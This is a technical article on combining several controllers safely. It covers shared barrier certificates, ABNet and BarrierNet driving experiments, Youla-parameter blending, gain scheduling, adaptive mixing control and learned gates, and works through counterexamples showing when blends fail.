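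The repair makes B slower. From a start at 1 m and 1 m/s, the original B brought the cart to within 10 cm of the wall in 0.73 seconds. The same trip now takes 2.3 seconds because the shared certificate limits the approach speed to p. But the new B can work with weaker brakes. Within the certified set, at distances up to 1 m, the condition never requires the cart to accelerate away from the wall at more than 1 m/s², while the original B braked at up to 3.5 m/s².

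All the controllers in a blend need one certificate in common, and sharing certificates in pairs is not enough. The new B also satisfies the condition for ψ = v + 5p, with a second rate of 1, so it shares one certificate with A and another with the original B. An equal blend of all three is u = −6v − 10.3p. Its characteristic equation, s² + 6s + 10.3 = 0, has complex roots, so the cart hits the wall again.

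### How ABNet builds the sharing in

Networks that learn their barrier rates separately usually end up with different ones. The *ABNet* architecture forces the rates that matter to be equal.

Its building block is the BarrierNet, a final network layer that Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2021. The layers before it read an observation z, such as a camera image, and output a proposed command and the barrier rates. The BarrierNet layer then solves a small optimisation problem. It finds the command u that minimises

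½uᵀHu + Fᵀu

subject to the barrier condition for every safety constraint and the limits on the command. Without the constraints, the solution would be the proposed command, −H⁻¹F. With them, the layer moves the command as far as the conditions require. Because the solution is differentiable, training can adjust the proposal and the rates together.

An ABNet runs several of these layers, called heads, in parallel. For a system of relative degree two, such as a car whose commands are acceleration and steering rate, the intermediate function is

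ψ = dh/dt + a(z)·h,

where a(z) is a learned rate that all heads share. Head k then enforces dψ/dt ≥ −b_k(z_k)·ψ, with its own learned rate b_k and, if the designer wishes, its own observation z_k. One head might look at the left lane boundary and another at the right. The output is Σ w_k u_k, with learned weights that are non-negative and add up to one. This is the same arrangement as in the repaired cart, where the first rate is common and the second is free.

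Engineers can train all the heads jointly, or train them one at a time and join them later. Heads trained separately each learn their own a(z). Xiao and colleagues then take one head's function, or the average of all of them, and install it in every head. They either train the weights a little longer or set them in inverse proportion to each head's test loss, so that heads with losses of 0.01 and 0.03 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Installing a new a(z) changes a head's commands, as it did when B's −10v − 25p became −6v − 5p, so the losses should come from tests run after the exchange.

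The paper's first theorem is that an ABNet keeps an initially safe system safe. Its proof is the one above with ψ in place of h. The blend satisfies the condition on ψ with the rate Σ w_k b_k, so ψ stays non-negative, and therefore h does too.

The theorem as stated requires only h ≥ 0 at the start, but the guarantee also needs ψ ≥ 0 there. The proof relies on the claim that one can always choose the functions to make ψ non-negative at the start. In a trained network, however, the network outputs a(z), so someone has to check that ψ ≥ 0 at the start.

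### Merging two ABNets

Xiao and colleagues state in a second theorem that a blend of two ABNets is also safe. They omit the proof because it is similar to that of the first theorem. They do not state that the two ABNets must share their lower-level functions, and without this condition the second theorem is false.

The cart provides a counterexample. Let each head propose an acceleration far towards the wall, so that its optimisation returns the lowest acceleration the barrier condition permits. Build two ABNets with two heads each and equal weights:

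- The first has the shared rate a = 1 and second rates 0.5 and 1.5. Its heads give −1.5v − 0.5p and −2.5v − 1.5p, which average to −2v − p.
- The second has the shared rate a = 5 and second rates 4 and 6. Its heads give −9v − 20p and −11v − 30p, which average to −10v − 25p.

Each ABNet satisfies the first theorem and keeps the cart from hitting the wall. But their outputs are identical to those of the original controllers A and B, so an equal blend of the two drives the cart into the wall.

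If both ABNets use the same a(z), the second theorem is true and hardly needs a separate proof, because a blend of two blends is one larger blend. Each head's weight in the larger blend is its weight within its ABNet times the weight of that ABNet, and these products still add up to one. Xiao and colleagues may have intended this, since they use the same symbol for the shared parameters throughout and say that the fusion works "similarly" to that of single heads. Anyone who relies on the theorem to add a new skill to an existing ABNet should check that both ABNets use the same a(z).

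### When the learned functions change with each observation

Even when the heads share a(z), the proof shows only that ψ stays non-negative within one sampling interval, because it assumes the observation is constant between samples. When a new image arrives, the network may compute a different a(z), and therefore a different ψ.

Suppose the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s. With a = 5, ψ is 1, so the state is certified. A new observation then lowers a to 1, and ψ drops to −3. If the second rate is also 1, the cart follows p = (1 − 3t)e^(−t) and hits the wall after a third of a second, even though every head uses the same new rate. Increasing a would have been harmless, because it enlarges the certified set.

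A gradual change causes the same problem in a milder form. If a varies smoothly in time and the controller ignores this, the cart has

dψ/dt = −bψ + (da/dt)·p.

When ψ = 0, a decrease in a pushes the state out of the certified set. The theorem in the BarrierNet paper requires the learned functions to be Lipschitz continuous, but this limits only how fast they change with the observation, and the observation can jump. The paper includes the derivative of the learned rate in its formula for a wheeled robot, then notes that this derivative could be set to zero because the controller works in discrete steps. The ABNet paper omits the derivative.

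An engineer can keep the derivative in the condition, which makes the cart brake harder while *a* is falling, but it is simpler to hold *a* fixed during operation. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) does this in a later design, where the barrier rates are set during training and then stay the same in every state.

### The driving experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested ABNet in VISTA, a simulator that generates driving scenes from recordings of real drives. The training data consisted of 400,000 camera images, each paired with a command from a model predictive controller. In the tests, a parked car stood between 0.1 and 1.5 m to either side of the reference line. Each controller drove 100 runs with clean images and 100 with random noise of up to half the image's magnitude. If the driven car stopped in front of the parked one, the run counts as neither a crash nor a pass.

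| Controller | Crashed | Passed | Crashed, with noise | Passed, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 6% | 94% | 31% | 69% |
| Ordinary network, merged by dropout | 8% | 92% | 28% | 72% |
| Separately trained ordinary networks, merged | 9% | 91% | 27% | 73% |
| Barrier layer with fixed rates | 4% | 39% | 1% | 37% |
| Single BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 23% | 37% |
| BarrierNets merged without ABNet's sharing | 2% | 35% | 24% | 39% |
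| ABNet, 10 heads | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Merging by dropout means running one network several times with random parts switched off and combining the results. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that merging ordinary networks can make safety worse. The evidence is weak because the difference is two or three crashes in 100 runs, and the order reverses with noisy images.

ABNet's advantage over the single BarrierNet under noise is much too large to be due to chance. The theorem does not explain it, because the paper lists the same theoretical guarantee for both. Part of the difference is that the single BarrierNet mostly learned to brake hard and often stopped in front of the obstacle, while ABNet learned to steer around it.

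The comparison with merged BarrierNets comes closest to isolating the effect of sharing. They share no functions and crashed about as often as a single BarrierNet, but they also combine commands by a different rule, based on Gaussian kernels, so sharing isn't the only difference. Xiao and colleagues also merged two ABNets into one with 20 heads, the case their second theorem covers, and it didn't crash in either test.

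Averaging reduced noise in the commands in a simpler task, where a robot drove around a single obstacle with 10% noise on its inputs. The largest standard deviation of the acceleration command was 0.047 for a single BarrierNet, 0.030 for ten heads and 0.013 for 100. With 100 heads, the deviation fell by a factor of 3.6 rather than the factor of ten expected from independent errors, probably because all the heads received the same noisy input. The mean squared error against the training commands did not fall steadily with more heads. It was 0.014 for the single BarrierNet, 0.008 for ten heads and 0.012 for 100.

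### Why a BarrierNet with a guarantee can crash

Xiao and colleagues attribute the BarrierNet crashes to the gaps between samples. The layer enforces the barrier condition only when it computes a command, not while the car holds that command. Badly learned barrier rates make the gaps more dangerous.

A cart whose velocity the controller sets directly shows how. With the margin p and the rate α, the fastest permitted approach speed is αp. If the cart holds this speed for T seconds, the new distance is

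p − αpT = (1 − αT)p,

which is negative if αT is greater than 1. At ten commands per second, any rate above 10 per second can therefore drive the cart through the wall, although it satisfied the condition at every sample. A network that learns its rates by imitation has nothing in this training objective that keeps α below 1/T.

The crash rates support this explanation. The barrier layer with fixed rates crashed in 1% of the noisy runs, compared with 23% for the BarrierNet, whose rates depend on the image. But the problem of changing functions could also explain this difference. Noise makes a(z) jump from one image to the next, and every drop can put the car outside its certified set. The experiments do not separate the two causes, since fixed rates avoid both. A useful further test would record ψ just before and after each new image.

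The BarrierNet paper had already listed the gaps between samples as a limitation, and suggested computing new commands when events require it instead of at fixed times. Another limitation is that the designer has to fix the number of safety constraints before training. The ABNet paper adds that the method depends on a model of the dynamics, an accurate estimate of the state (which is hard to get from images), and a safety specification (which may be unknown for some tasks).

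### Later versions and a less favourable test

In 2025, Xiao and colleagues published a revised ABNet, now short for "Adaptive explicit-Barrier Net", in which the barriers appear in a closed-form expression. According to Wong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ABNet, this closed form handles at most two linear constraints. They had to return to numerical optimisation for three.

ABNet did poorly in tests with several constraints. In 100 simulated runs with noise, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal past three round obstacles. ABNet's optimisation had a solution at every step in only 35% of the runs, compared with 44% for a single BarrierNet. The blending theorem assumes that the controllers satisfy the safety condition, so its guarantee does not apply when a head cannot find a command that satisfies it.

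In the driving simulator, ABNet crashed in 75% of runs when it had to satisfy a lane constraint as well as avoid the obstacle. Without the lane constraint it never crashed, but it spent 31% of the time outside the lane. The single BarrierNet also never crashed without the lane constraint, and it passed the obstacle every time, so the retest did not reproduce ABNet's lower crash rate. ABNet kept a larger safety margin, however. Comparisons between the two papers need caution, because the ordinary network crashed in 85% of runs in the retest but only 6% in the 2024 paper.

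PoSafeNet responds to conflicting constraints by ranking them. For a constraint of the form A·u ≥ c, it corrects a proposed command by the smallest amount that satisfies the constraint:

u + max(0, c − A·u)·Aᵀ/|A|².

The controller applies such corrections one after another, with the most important constraint last, because later corrections can override earlier ones. Where two constraints have no clear ranking, different heads apply them in different orders, and the controller either picks one head or blends them all. It always produced a command in the three-obstacle task and did not crash in the driving test with the lane constraint.

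Blending these heads can be unsafe when they satisfy different constraints. Suppose one constraint requires u ≥ 1 and another requires u ≤ −1, as when avoiding one hazard requires a left turn and avoiding another requires a right turn. A head that applies the first constraint last outputs 1, and a head that applies the second one last outputs −1. Each output satisfies one constraint, but their equal blend is 0, which violates both.

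Wong and colleagues guarantee safety for a blend only under additional geometric conditions, for example if all the heads' commands satisfy all the constraints. Otherwise, they call blending a heuristic. One sufficient condition for two constraints is that some command satisfies both and that A₁·A₂ ≥ 0, which means that a correction for one never works against the other. This condition can fail in a narrow gap between two obstacles, where the directions away from them are opposed. If the designer ranks the constraints instead, every head satisfies the top-ranked one, and so does the blend, by the blending theorem. Wong and colleagues state that their navigation and robot-arm tasks meet the conditions but that the driving task may not, so its result is only empirical.

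### Blending Youla parameters instead of commands

Linear controllers for a linear machine can be blended without a common certificate. The stabilising controllers of a linear plant (the machine without its controller) do not in general form a convex set, as the triple integrator showed and as Furieri, Zheng and colleagues note in *An Input-Output Parametrization of Stabilizing Controllers* (2019). However, the Youla parameterization describes each stabilising controller by a parameter Q, and these parameters do form a convex set, so a weighted average of them gives another stabilising controller.

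The idea is easiest to see for a plant G that is already stable. Its measured output is y = Gu + d, where d is the effect of disturbances. A controller with a model of the plant can subtract the predicted output Gu from the measurement to get d. Let it respond with u = Qd, where Q is a stable linear rule that may use past values of d. The output is then

y = d + GQd.

Every stable Q gives a stabilising controller, and every stabilising linear controller corresponds to some stable Q. The weighted sum Σ w_k Q_k is stable because each Q_k is stable, so it also gives a stabilising controller. Since the weights add to one, the resulting u and y are the weighted averages of the commands and outputs the original controllers would have produced under the same disturbances.

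An unstable plant first has to be factored into stable parts, G = M⁻¹N. de Oliveira and Zheng (2022), in *Convex Parameterization of Stabilizing Controllers and its LMI-based Computation via Filtering*, show that the stabilising controllers are then exactly K = YX⁻¹, where X and Y are stable and satisfy

MX − NY = I.

The set of stable pairs (X, Y) that satisfy the equation is convex, because a weighted average of any two such pairs also satisfies it and is stable. Youla's formula generates all these pairs from a single free parameter Q, and a weighted average of two Qs gives the same weighted average of their pairs.

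One of the examples of de Oliveira and Zheng is a plant that follows y(t+1) = −y(t) + u(t). Without control, y would alternate in sign forever. Two controllers, u = 0.5y and u = 1.5y, both stabilise it. From y = 1, the first produces 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on, and the second produces 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. The equal Youla blend works out as

u(t) = y(t) + 0.25·y(t−1),

and it produces 1, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.0625, which is exactly the average of the two sequences. Neither original controller needed a memory, but the blend has to remember the previous measurement. Averaging the commands would have given u = y, which happens to work better here because it brings the output to zero in one step. The Youla blend has the advantage that it is stable for every pair of stabilising controllers and every choice of fixed weights.

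It also preserves more than stability. Since the whole response is an average, the blend respects any convex limit on outputs or commands that all the original controllers would have respected from the same start and under the same disturbances. The cart is an example. If its controller measures both p and v and starts with an empty memory, the equal Youla blend of the original A and B follows

p = ½e^(−t) + ½(1 + 4t)e^(−5t)

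from the start at which the command blend hit the wall. Both terms are positive, so this cart never reaches the wall, although A and B have no common certificate. Command blending evaluates both controllers at a state that neither would have reached alone. Youla blending averages the commands that each would have given along its own path. The protection does not extend to non-convex limits, such as keeping clear of an obstacle.

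All this depends on knowing the plant. Command blending of two fixed gains needs no model while the machine is running, but the Youla blend contains one. The factors M and N can always be computed for a finite-dimensional linear plant that can be stabilised from its measurements. For more general plants, they may be hard to find or may not exist. Furieri and colleagues avoid the factors by working with the four responses of y and u to disturbances in the measurement and the command. These responses must satisfy linear equations that contain G, so this method still needs a model of the plant.

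A computer satisfies such equations only approximately. Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2019), in *System-level, Input-output and New Parameterizations of Stabilizing Controllers, and Their Numerical Computation*, prove that small errors in them are harmless if the plant is stable but can destabilise the closed loop if it is not. The form with a single equation, MX − NY = I, is more robust to errors. De Oliveira and Zheng show that the controller remains stabilising as long as the norm of the error, meaning its largest amplification at any frequency, is below one. These results cover only linear plants and controllers, so they do not apply to neural networks such as the heads of an ABNet.

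## Mixing weights that change during operation

In practice, a gate recomputes the mixing weights many times a second from the state, a camera image or an estimate of the machine's properties. The weights can change almost freely if the controllers share a certificate. If each controller has only its own, changing the weights can make the machine unsafe even when every fixed choice of weights is safe. If the weights may be negative or need not add up to one, the combined controller inherits no safety guarantee.

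### When the weights may move freely

The proof that blending preserves a shared barrier condition uses only the weights at the current instant, so it doesn't matter what they were earlier or whether they were chosen by a formula, by a neural network or at random. They only have to be non-negative, add up to one and leave the closed loop well defined, meaning that the machine's equation of motion has a solution. A gate that is Lipschitz continuous in the state meets this last requirement. So does a gate that jumps at certain times, if it jumps only finitely often in any finite period.

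A gate that jumps at a border between states can leave the equation of motion without a solution. Suppose the controller directly sets the velocity of a cart at distance p from a wall, and the shared condition is dp/dt ≥ −p. One controller commands −1 m/s and the other 1 m/s, and both satisfy the condition as long as p is at least 1 m. The gate picks the first controller at 2 m and beyond, and the second below 2 m. A cart that reaches 2 m from farther out cannot stay there, because the command at 2 m is −1 m/s, and it cannot move closer to the wall, because the command just below 2 m sends it back. Strictly speaking, the equation has no solution from then on.

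The usual solution, due to the mathematician Aleksei Filippov, is to let the velocity at such a border be a convex combination of the velocities on its two sides. Here the cart would stop at 2 m. A convex combination of two permitted commands is itself permitted, so the guarantee survives if h has a continuous gradient and the barrier condition also holds in a thin layer outside the set. The layer is needed because, without Lipschitz continuity, the condition inside the set does not rule out every escape. A real controller that issues ten commands a second would make the cart jitter by 10 cm, which is safe but strains the motor. A gate that switches gradually between 1.9 and 2.1 m brings the cart to rest instead.

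A shared certificate also protects against noise in the gate. If a faulty sensor feeds only the gate, the weights will be wrong but still convex, so the blend still satisfies the condition. This protection does not extend to noise in the state that the controllers use, because their individual commands may then violate the condition.

### Weights outside the convex range

For the plant dx/dt = u, the controllers u = −x and u = −3x both bring x to zero. With weights of 2 and −1, which add up to one, the combined command is −2x + 3x = x, so x grows exponentially. Non-negative weights that don't add up to one can fail too. The plant dx/dt = x + u is stable under both u = −2x and u = −3x, but with weights of 0.1 each, the combined command is only −0.5x and x again grows exponentially. *Cocktail*, a method for mixing neural network controllers, allows such weights, so its output must be verified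 as a new controller.

### A gate that defeats two safe controllers

The remaining case is the one in which every fixed blend is safe but the controllers share no certificate. Consider a plant with two state variables that follows velocity commands exactly, so dx₁/dt = u₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂. The safe set is the disc of radius 5 around the origin. The two controllers are:

- Controller 1: u₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂, u₂ = −100x₁ − x₂
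- Controller 2: u₁ = −x₁ + 100x₂, u₂ = −10x₁ − x₂

Both make the state spiral clockwise into the origin. If controller 1 has a fixed weight w, the blend is

u₁ = −x₁ + bx₂, u₂ = −cx₁ − x₂, with b = 100 − 90w and c = 10 + 90w.

The function V = cx₁² + bx₂² is a certificate for this blend. Its derivative is dV/dt = −2V, because the x₁x₂ terms cancel. Since b and c both lie between 10 and 100, V lies between 10 and 100 times the squared distance from the origin. The distance can therefore grow by a factor of at most √10, so a state that starts at distance 1 stays within 3.17 under every fixed blend.

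Now let a gate use controller 1 where x₁x₂ is negative and controller 2 elsewhere, and start at (1, 0). The state immediately moves to negative x₂, so controller 1 takes over. It turns the state at √(10 × 100) = 31.6 radians per second, so a quarter turn takes 0.0497 s. Controller 1's certificate, 100x₁² + 10x₂², starts at 100 and shrinks by the factor e^(−2 × 0.0497) on the way. At the end of the quarter turn x₁ is zero, which gives

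x₂ = −√10 · e^(−0.0497) = −3.01.

Both coordinates then become negative, and the gate switches to controller 2, whose ellipses are long in the x₁ direction. Another quarter turn multiplies the distance by the same factor, and after 0.10 s the state is at about (−9.05, 0), far outside the safe set. After 0.2 s it is at about (82, 0).

At every state, this gate picks the controller that pushes outwards harder. The opposite gate, with the same two controllers, takes the state from (1, 0) to about (−0.09, 0) in the same time. The jumps in the weights do not cause the outward motion, because the state crosses each axis at full speed and the equation of motion has an ordinary solution. A steep but continuous gate would produce nearly the same path.

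### Common Lyapunov functions, dwell times and slow weights

A common Lyapunov function would remove the danger, since it decreases under every blend at every instant. The two controllers here have none, or the gate could not have driven the state away. To create one, an engineer can add damping. The squared distance r² changes at the rate

d(r²)/dt = −2r² + 2(b − c)x₁x₂,

and 2x₁x₂ is never larger in size than r². The difference b − c is at most 90 in size, so if both controllers had −46 in place of −1 as the damping coefficient, r² would decrease under both and any gate would be safe. Restricting the gate also works. With the original damping, the weight w can move in any way between 0.489 and 0.511, where b and c differ by less than 2. For linear controllers in general, a computer can search for a common quadratic Lyapunov function by convex optimisation.

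A minimum dwell time forces the gate to keep each controller running for a set time before switching. Over T seconds with one controller, the state's distance from the origin is multiplied by at most √10 · e^(−T), which is below one if T exceeds 1.15 s. With a dwell time of 1.2 s, the state is therefore closer to the origin at each switch than at the one before, and if it starts at distance 1, it never gets beyond 3.17. Hassani, Hespanha and colleagues note in *Stability Analysis of Robust Multiple Model Adaptive Control* that a long enough dwell time always exists for switching among stable linear systems. However, the system may deteriorate to an unacceptable level before the gate can switch again, according to Lövi (2025) in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control with Blending in State Space*. One remedy is to allow an earlier switch if the error exceeds a threshold.

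If the weights move slowly, the certificate of the current blend can follow them. When w changes, b and c change too, and V gains an extra term:

dV/dt = −2V + 90(dw/dt)(x₁² − x₂²).

The extra term is at most 9V times the weight's rate of change, so V keeps falling if the weight changes by less than 2/9 per second. Switching completely from one controller to the other then takes more than 4.5 s, and the limit of 3.17 holds again.

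This speed limit is stricter than stability requires. A complete handover multiplies V by at most ten, however fast it is, and the damping reverses that increase in 1.15 s. A single switch therefore cannot destabilise the loop, but it can drive the state out of the safe set. If the gate above switches once, at 0.05 s, and then stays with controller 2, the state still reaches −9.05 before it spirals back to the origin.

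### Gain scheduling in flight control

Aircraft controllers have used changing mixing weights for decades. According to Lövi, autopilot gains that worked at low altitude and moderate speed in the 1950s often made new high-performance aircraft unstable at other altitudes and speeds. Engineers responded with gain scheduling, in which they design a linear controller for each of several flight conditions, defined for example by altitude and Mach number, and interpolate between the controllers as the measured condition changes. An aircraft halfway between the design points for Mach 0.6 and Mach 0.8 might use the average of the two sets of gains. Lövi writes that modern flight control systems, gas turbines and chemical plants often use gain scheduling because it is transparent and easy to certify.

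The standard analysis checks stability with the flight condition frozen, and generally assumes that the condition changes slowly. This assumption often holds for altitude and Mach number, which change over many seconds while the control loop reacts in fractions of a second. It is less reliable for a schedule based on angle of attack, which a sharp manoeuvre can change about as fast as the controller acts. Linear parameter-varying control, a refinement of gain scheduling, accounts for this variation in the design and uses convex optimisation to find controllers with a stability guarantee.

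The frozen analysis also has to cover the conditions between the design points, where engineers have interpolated the controllers' gains, poles and zeros, internal matrices, or commands. Kuipers and Ioannou (2010), in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control With Mixing*, warn that interpolating any of these can make the loop unstable even at a fixed setting, as averaging the gains did for the triple integrator.

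### Adaptive mixing control

Gain scheduling requires a measurement of whatever should set the weights. If the relevant property of the machine is unknown, the gate has to work from an estimate. This is adaptive mixing control, which Kuipers and Ioannou had introduced in 2008 with a small teaching example. The plant is 1/(s − θ), which means

dy/dt = θy + u,

where θ is an unknown constant between −2.5 and 2.5. A controller u = −ky puts the pole of the closed loop at θ − k, and the specification asks for a pole between −5 and −3. No single gain achieves this for every θ, because the possible values of θ span 5 units and the permitted poles only 2. Three gains do it together:

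| Gain k | Range of θ it serves | Resulting pole |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | −5 to −3 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −5 to −3 |
| 2.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | −5 to −3 |

The gate mixes two gains only where neighbouring ranges overlap. Both gains meet the specification there, and so does any gain between them. The weights come from smooth bump functions, each of which is zero outside its gain's range. At θ = 0.75, for example, the gain of 5.5 has a weight of 0.38 and the gain of 4 has a weight of 0.62, so the mixed gain is 4.57 and the pole is at −3.8.

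Since θ is unknown, the gate uses an estimate of it. The estimator compares dy/dt − u with the estimate times y, filtering the measured signals so that it does not have to differentiate y. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference, keeping the estimate between −2.5 and 2.5.

Suppose that θ is 2.5 but the estimate is −2.5. The gate selects the gain of 2.5, which puts the pole at 0. The output then stays constant instead of decaying, and a constant disturbance makes it grow steadily. If θ were −2.5, the pole would be at −5 and the output would decay quickly, so the estimator finds a large error and corrects the estimate.

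The stability proof makes this idea precise in four steps, the first three of which assume an exact model without disturbances:

1. Freeze the estimate at any value q, right or wrong, and suppose that the estimation error is zero. The signals then satisfy dy/dt = qy + u. The gate has chosen a gain k(q) that suits q, so dy/dt = (q − k(q))y and the output decays. A loop that fails to settle must therefore show an estimation error. Control theorists call this property detectability.
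2. Write the whole loop as dx/dt = Ax, with the estimation error Cx, where A and C depend on the estimate. Detectability implies that there is a matrix L, also dependent on the estimate, for which A − LC is stable at every frozen estimate. The update rule keeps the total squared speed of the estimate finite, and a theorem on slowly varying systems shows that A − LC then remains stable while the estimate moves. The matrix L appears only in the proof, so nobody has to compute it.
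3. The real loop is dx/dt = (A − LC)x + L·(estimation error), a stable system with the error as its input. The update rule also keeps the total squared error finite, after scaling it by the recent size of u and y. A standard inequality, the Bellman–Gronwall lemma, then shows that u and y stay bounded, and it follows that the state tends to zero.
4. With disturbances or an inexact model, the error no longer dies out, but its mean square is small if the imperfections are small. Below a certain threshold the same argument shows that every signal stays bounded.

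The proof shows that this threshold exists but does not give its value. Kuipers and Ioannou looked for it by simulation at θ = 2.5, with a model error of the form (1 − μs)/(1 + μs), which acts roughly like a delay of 2μ seconds. With perfect knowledge of θ, the loop remained stable up to μ = 0.124. One can confirm this by hand, because with the gain of 5.5 the characteristic polynomial is

μs² + (1 − 8μ)s + 3,

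which is stable only for μ below 0.125. Adaptive mixing remained stable up to 0.12. A conventional adaptive controller, which used the same estimator but set its gain to the estimate plus 3, managed 0.113. The mixed gain does better because it stays constant once the estimate is above the overlap, so wobbles in the estimate no longer reach the command.

Inside an overlap, the advantage reverses. The mixed gain rises by 1.5 while the estimate rises by 0.5, so on average the mixed controller amplifies errors in the estimate three times as much as the conventional controller does. A wider overlap would reduce this amplification. A hard switch would be worse still, because a tiny error near the border would change the gain by 1.5 at once. Kuipers and Ioannou give sensor noise as one reason for making the gate continuous.

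The teaching example is easier to keep stable than most plants. For any θ below 2.5 and an exact model, y² decreases under all three gains, so it is a common Lyapunov function and no gate can destabilise the loop, even one designed to do so. The four-step proof matters because it also works for plants with more state variables, where gates like the one in the counterexample are possible. In 2010, Kuipers and Ioannou extended it to stable and unstable linear plants with one input and one output, whose unknown parameters lie in a known convex set. Their theorem also allows bounded sensor noise. It requires every admissible blend to stabilise the plant at every frozen parameter value. Blending Youla parameters ensures this.

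An airbreathing hypersonic aircraft is a more demanding application. In *Analysis of an Adaptive Mixing Control Scheme for an Airbreathing Hypersonic Vehicle*, Kuipers, Ioannou and colleagues considered a linearised model in which three aerodynamic and propulsion coefficients may each be off by 50%. They split the range of each coefficient into two overlapping halves and designed a controller for each of the eight combinations. Blending Youla parameters made every correct fixed mix stable, but they stressed that this does not prove that the adaptive loop is stable, which requires the same steps as above. They proved that the states stay bounded if the flexing of the airframe, which the design model omits, is small enough.

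Boundedness is a weak guarantee for an aircraft with altitude and speed limits, because the theorem does not specify the size of the bound. The state may make a large excursion while the estimate is still wrong. Certifying a safe set requires an explicit bound on that excursion or a separate safety mechanism.

A newer approach uses the weights to describe the plant instead of the controller. Lovi, Fidan and Nielsen (2024), in *Multiple Model Reference Adaptive Control with Blending for Non-Square Multivariable Systems*, represent the unknown plant as a convex combination of fixed "corner" models and estimate its weights during operation. They prove that all signals stay bounded and that the plant's state converges to that of a reference model. The proof assumes that the full state is measured, that the plant lies in a known set, and that some linear controller could make the plant identical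 to the reference model. The number of corner models can be a problem, because the basic construction needs 2^(n(n+m)) of them for n state variables and m inputs when every coefficient is uncertain. That is 64 for two states and one input, and about 17 million for four states and two inputs.

Lövi reports that such multiple-model methods converge at least ten times as fast in simulations as single-model ones, but notes that nobody has proved this. He also finds that proofs of stability and convergence in this field are often incomplete, particularly for designs that blend.

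### Weights from probabilities

Robust multiple model adaptive control, or RMMAC, sets the weights by probability. It runs several Kalman filters in parallel, each of which predicts the next measurement from a different model of the plant. The weight of each controller is the current probability that its model is the right one. If all models expect the same spread of prediction errors, the update is

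new pᵢ = pᵢ·e^(−mᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ·e^(−mⱼ),

where mᵢ is half the squared prediction error, measured in units of the expected spread.

These weights are always non-negative and add up to one, but they can change very fast. Suppose two models start with equal probability, and one measurement is three standard deviations from the first model's prediction and one from the second's. The second model's weight then jumps from 50% to 98% in a single sample. If the next measurement favours the first model equally strongly, the weights return to 50% each. Since each controller has a guarantee only for its own range of plants, how the weights change matters here, and an argument that assumes they change slowly does not apply.

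RMMAC performed well in simulations, but Kuipers and Ioannou pointed out in 2010 that it had no stability proof. Hassani and colleagues later proved that all signals stay bounded in a modified scheme, which selects the controller of the most probable model and keeps it for a minimum dwell time instead of blending controllers. The dwell time can keep a wrong controller active, but for at most (N + 1)·τ samples in total, where N is the number of models and τ the dwell time in samples. With four models and a dwell time of 20 samples, that is 100 samples. The proof covers plants that are stable without control, and errors in the form of the model are left to future work. The proof also requires bounded noise, although the Kalman filters assume Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. Hassani and colleagues do not prove stability for the original probability-weighted blend in their paper.

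Kuipers and Ioannou compared RMMAC with adaptive mixing and a switching scheme on two carts joined by a spring of unknown stiffness. All three used the same precomputed controllers and did well when the assumptions about noise and disturbances held. The switching scheme tended to change controllers several times before it had reliable data, which often caused a large initial swing. RMMAC usually had the smallest initial swing when the stiffness was near the end of its range.

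They then raised the power of the disturbance from 1 to 100 and increased its bandwidth without giving the controllers the new values. RMMAC performed much worse. Its prediction errors became so large that every e^(−m) rounded to zero, and the formula for the weights divided by zero. When this happened, the simulation kept the previous weights. The other two schemes performed reasonably well.

In adaptive mixing, blending the commands directly surprisingly worked better than blending Youla parameters, although only the Youla blend has a general guarantee for fixed weights. The Youla blend contains a model of the plant that changes with the estimate, so it reacts more strongly to estimation errors. For the direct blend, Kuipers and Ioannou had to check stability separately across the whole range of stiffness. They also concede that smooth mixing may respond to a sudden, large change in the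 plant more slowly than switching does.

### Learned gates

A system can also learn the gate from experience instead of deriving it from a model. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues, 2020) does this with an algorithm that receives a reward and a safety cost after each step. Despite the paper's title, the algorithm learns which of two controllers to run rather than mixing their commands. It estimates each controller's next reward and cost, with an optimistic margin for uncertainty, and picks the controller that gives up least on either objective.

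Their theorem bounds Pareto regret. One controller dominates another at a given state if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, and regret accumulates whenever the algorithm picks a dominated controller. With high probability, the regret over T steps grows no faster than √T·log T, so the average regret per step tends to zero. The bound assumes that rewards and costs depend linearly on known features of the situation, apart from random noise.

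This guarantee provides little assurance of safety. If the fast controller earns more reward and the safe one incurs less cost, as one would expect, neither dominates the other. Every choice then has zero regret, including always running the fast controller. In an example from the paper, one option scores 0 and 1 on two objectives and the other scores 2 and 0. The algorithm should pick the second option, because it is only 1 worse on the second objective, while the first option is 2 worse on the first. If the second objective is safety, this is the less safe option. The regret also compares the controllers only at the states the machine visits, so it does not penalise an earlier choice that led to a dangerous state.

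Gohari and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments with hazards. Each data point is an average over 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. The learned combination's reward and cost fell between those of its two controllers, so it was safer than the fast controller but less safe than the safe one. Even the "safe" controllers had no safety certificate, only an average cost below a threshold. Gohari and colleagues warn that careless switching can bring the machine into states that neither controller can handle.

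Agyei and Sarhadi (*Generalist AI Control*, 2026) trained one mixture of experts to control 25 different systems, including an aircraft model, an underwater vehicle and a chemical reactor. They trained it on 314,630 demonstrations from conventional controllers, one for each system. The gate's weights are non-negative and add up to one, but the three experts are parts of one network and have no certificates of their own, so there is no guarantee for a convex blend to preserve. The controller also needs a tag identifying the system, and it does not work on systems outside the training set. Agyei and Sarhadi state that a formal stability guarantee remains an open problem.

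Their measured results are good. The network tracked steps about as well as the conventional controllers, although it took 9.5 s to settle two masses joined by a spring, compared with 7.25 s for the conventional controller. When they limited the command for this system to a quarter of a unit, the conventional controller became unstable and the network did not. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the conventional controllers integrate the tracking error, and such integrators are known to cause problems when the command hits a limit unless the designer adds a correction.

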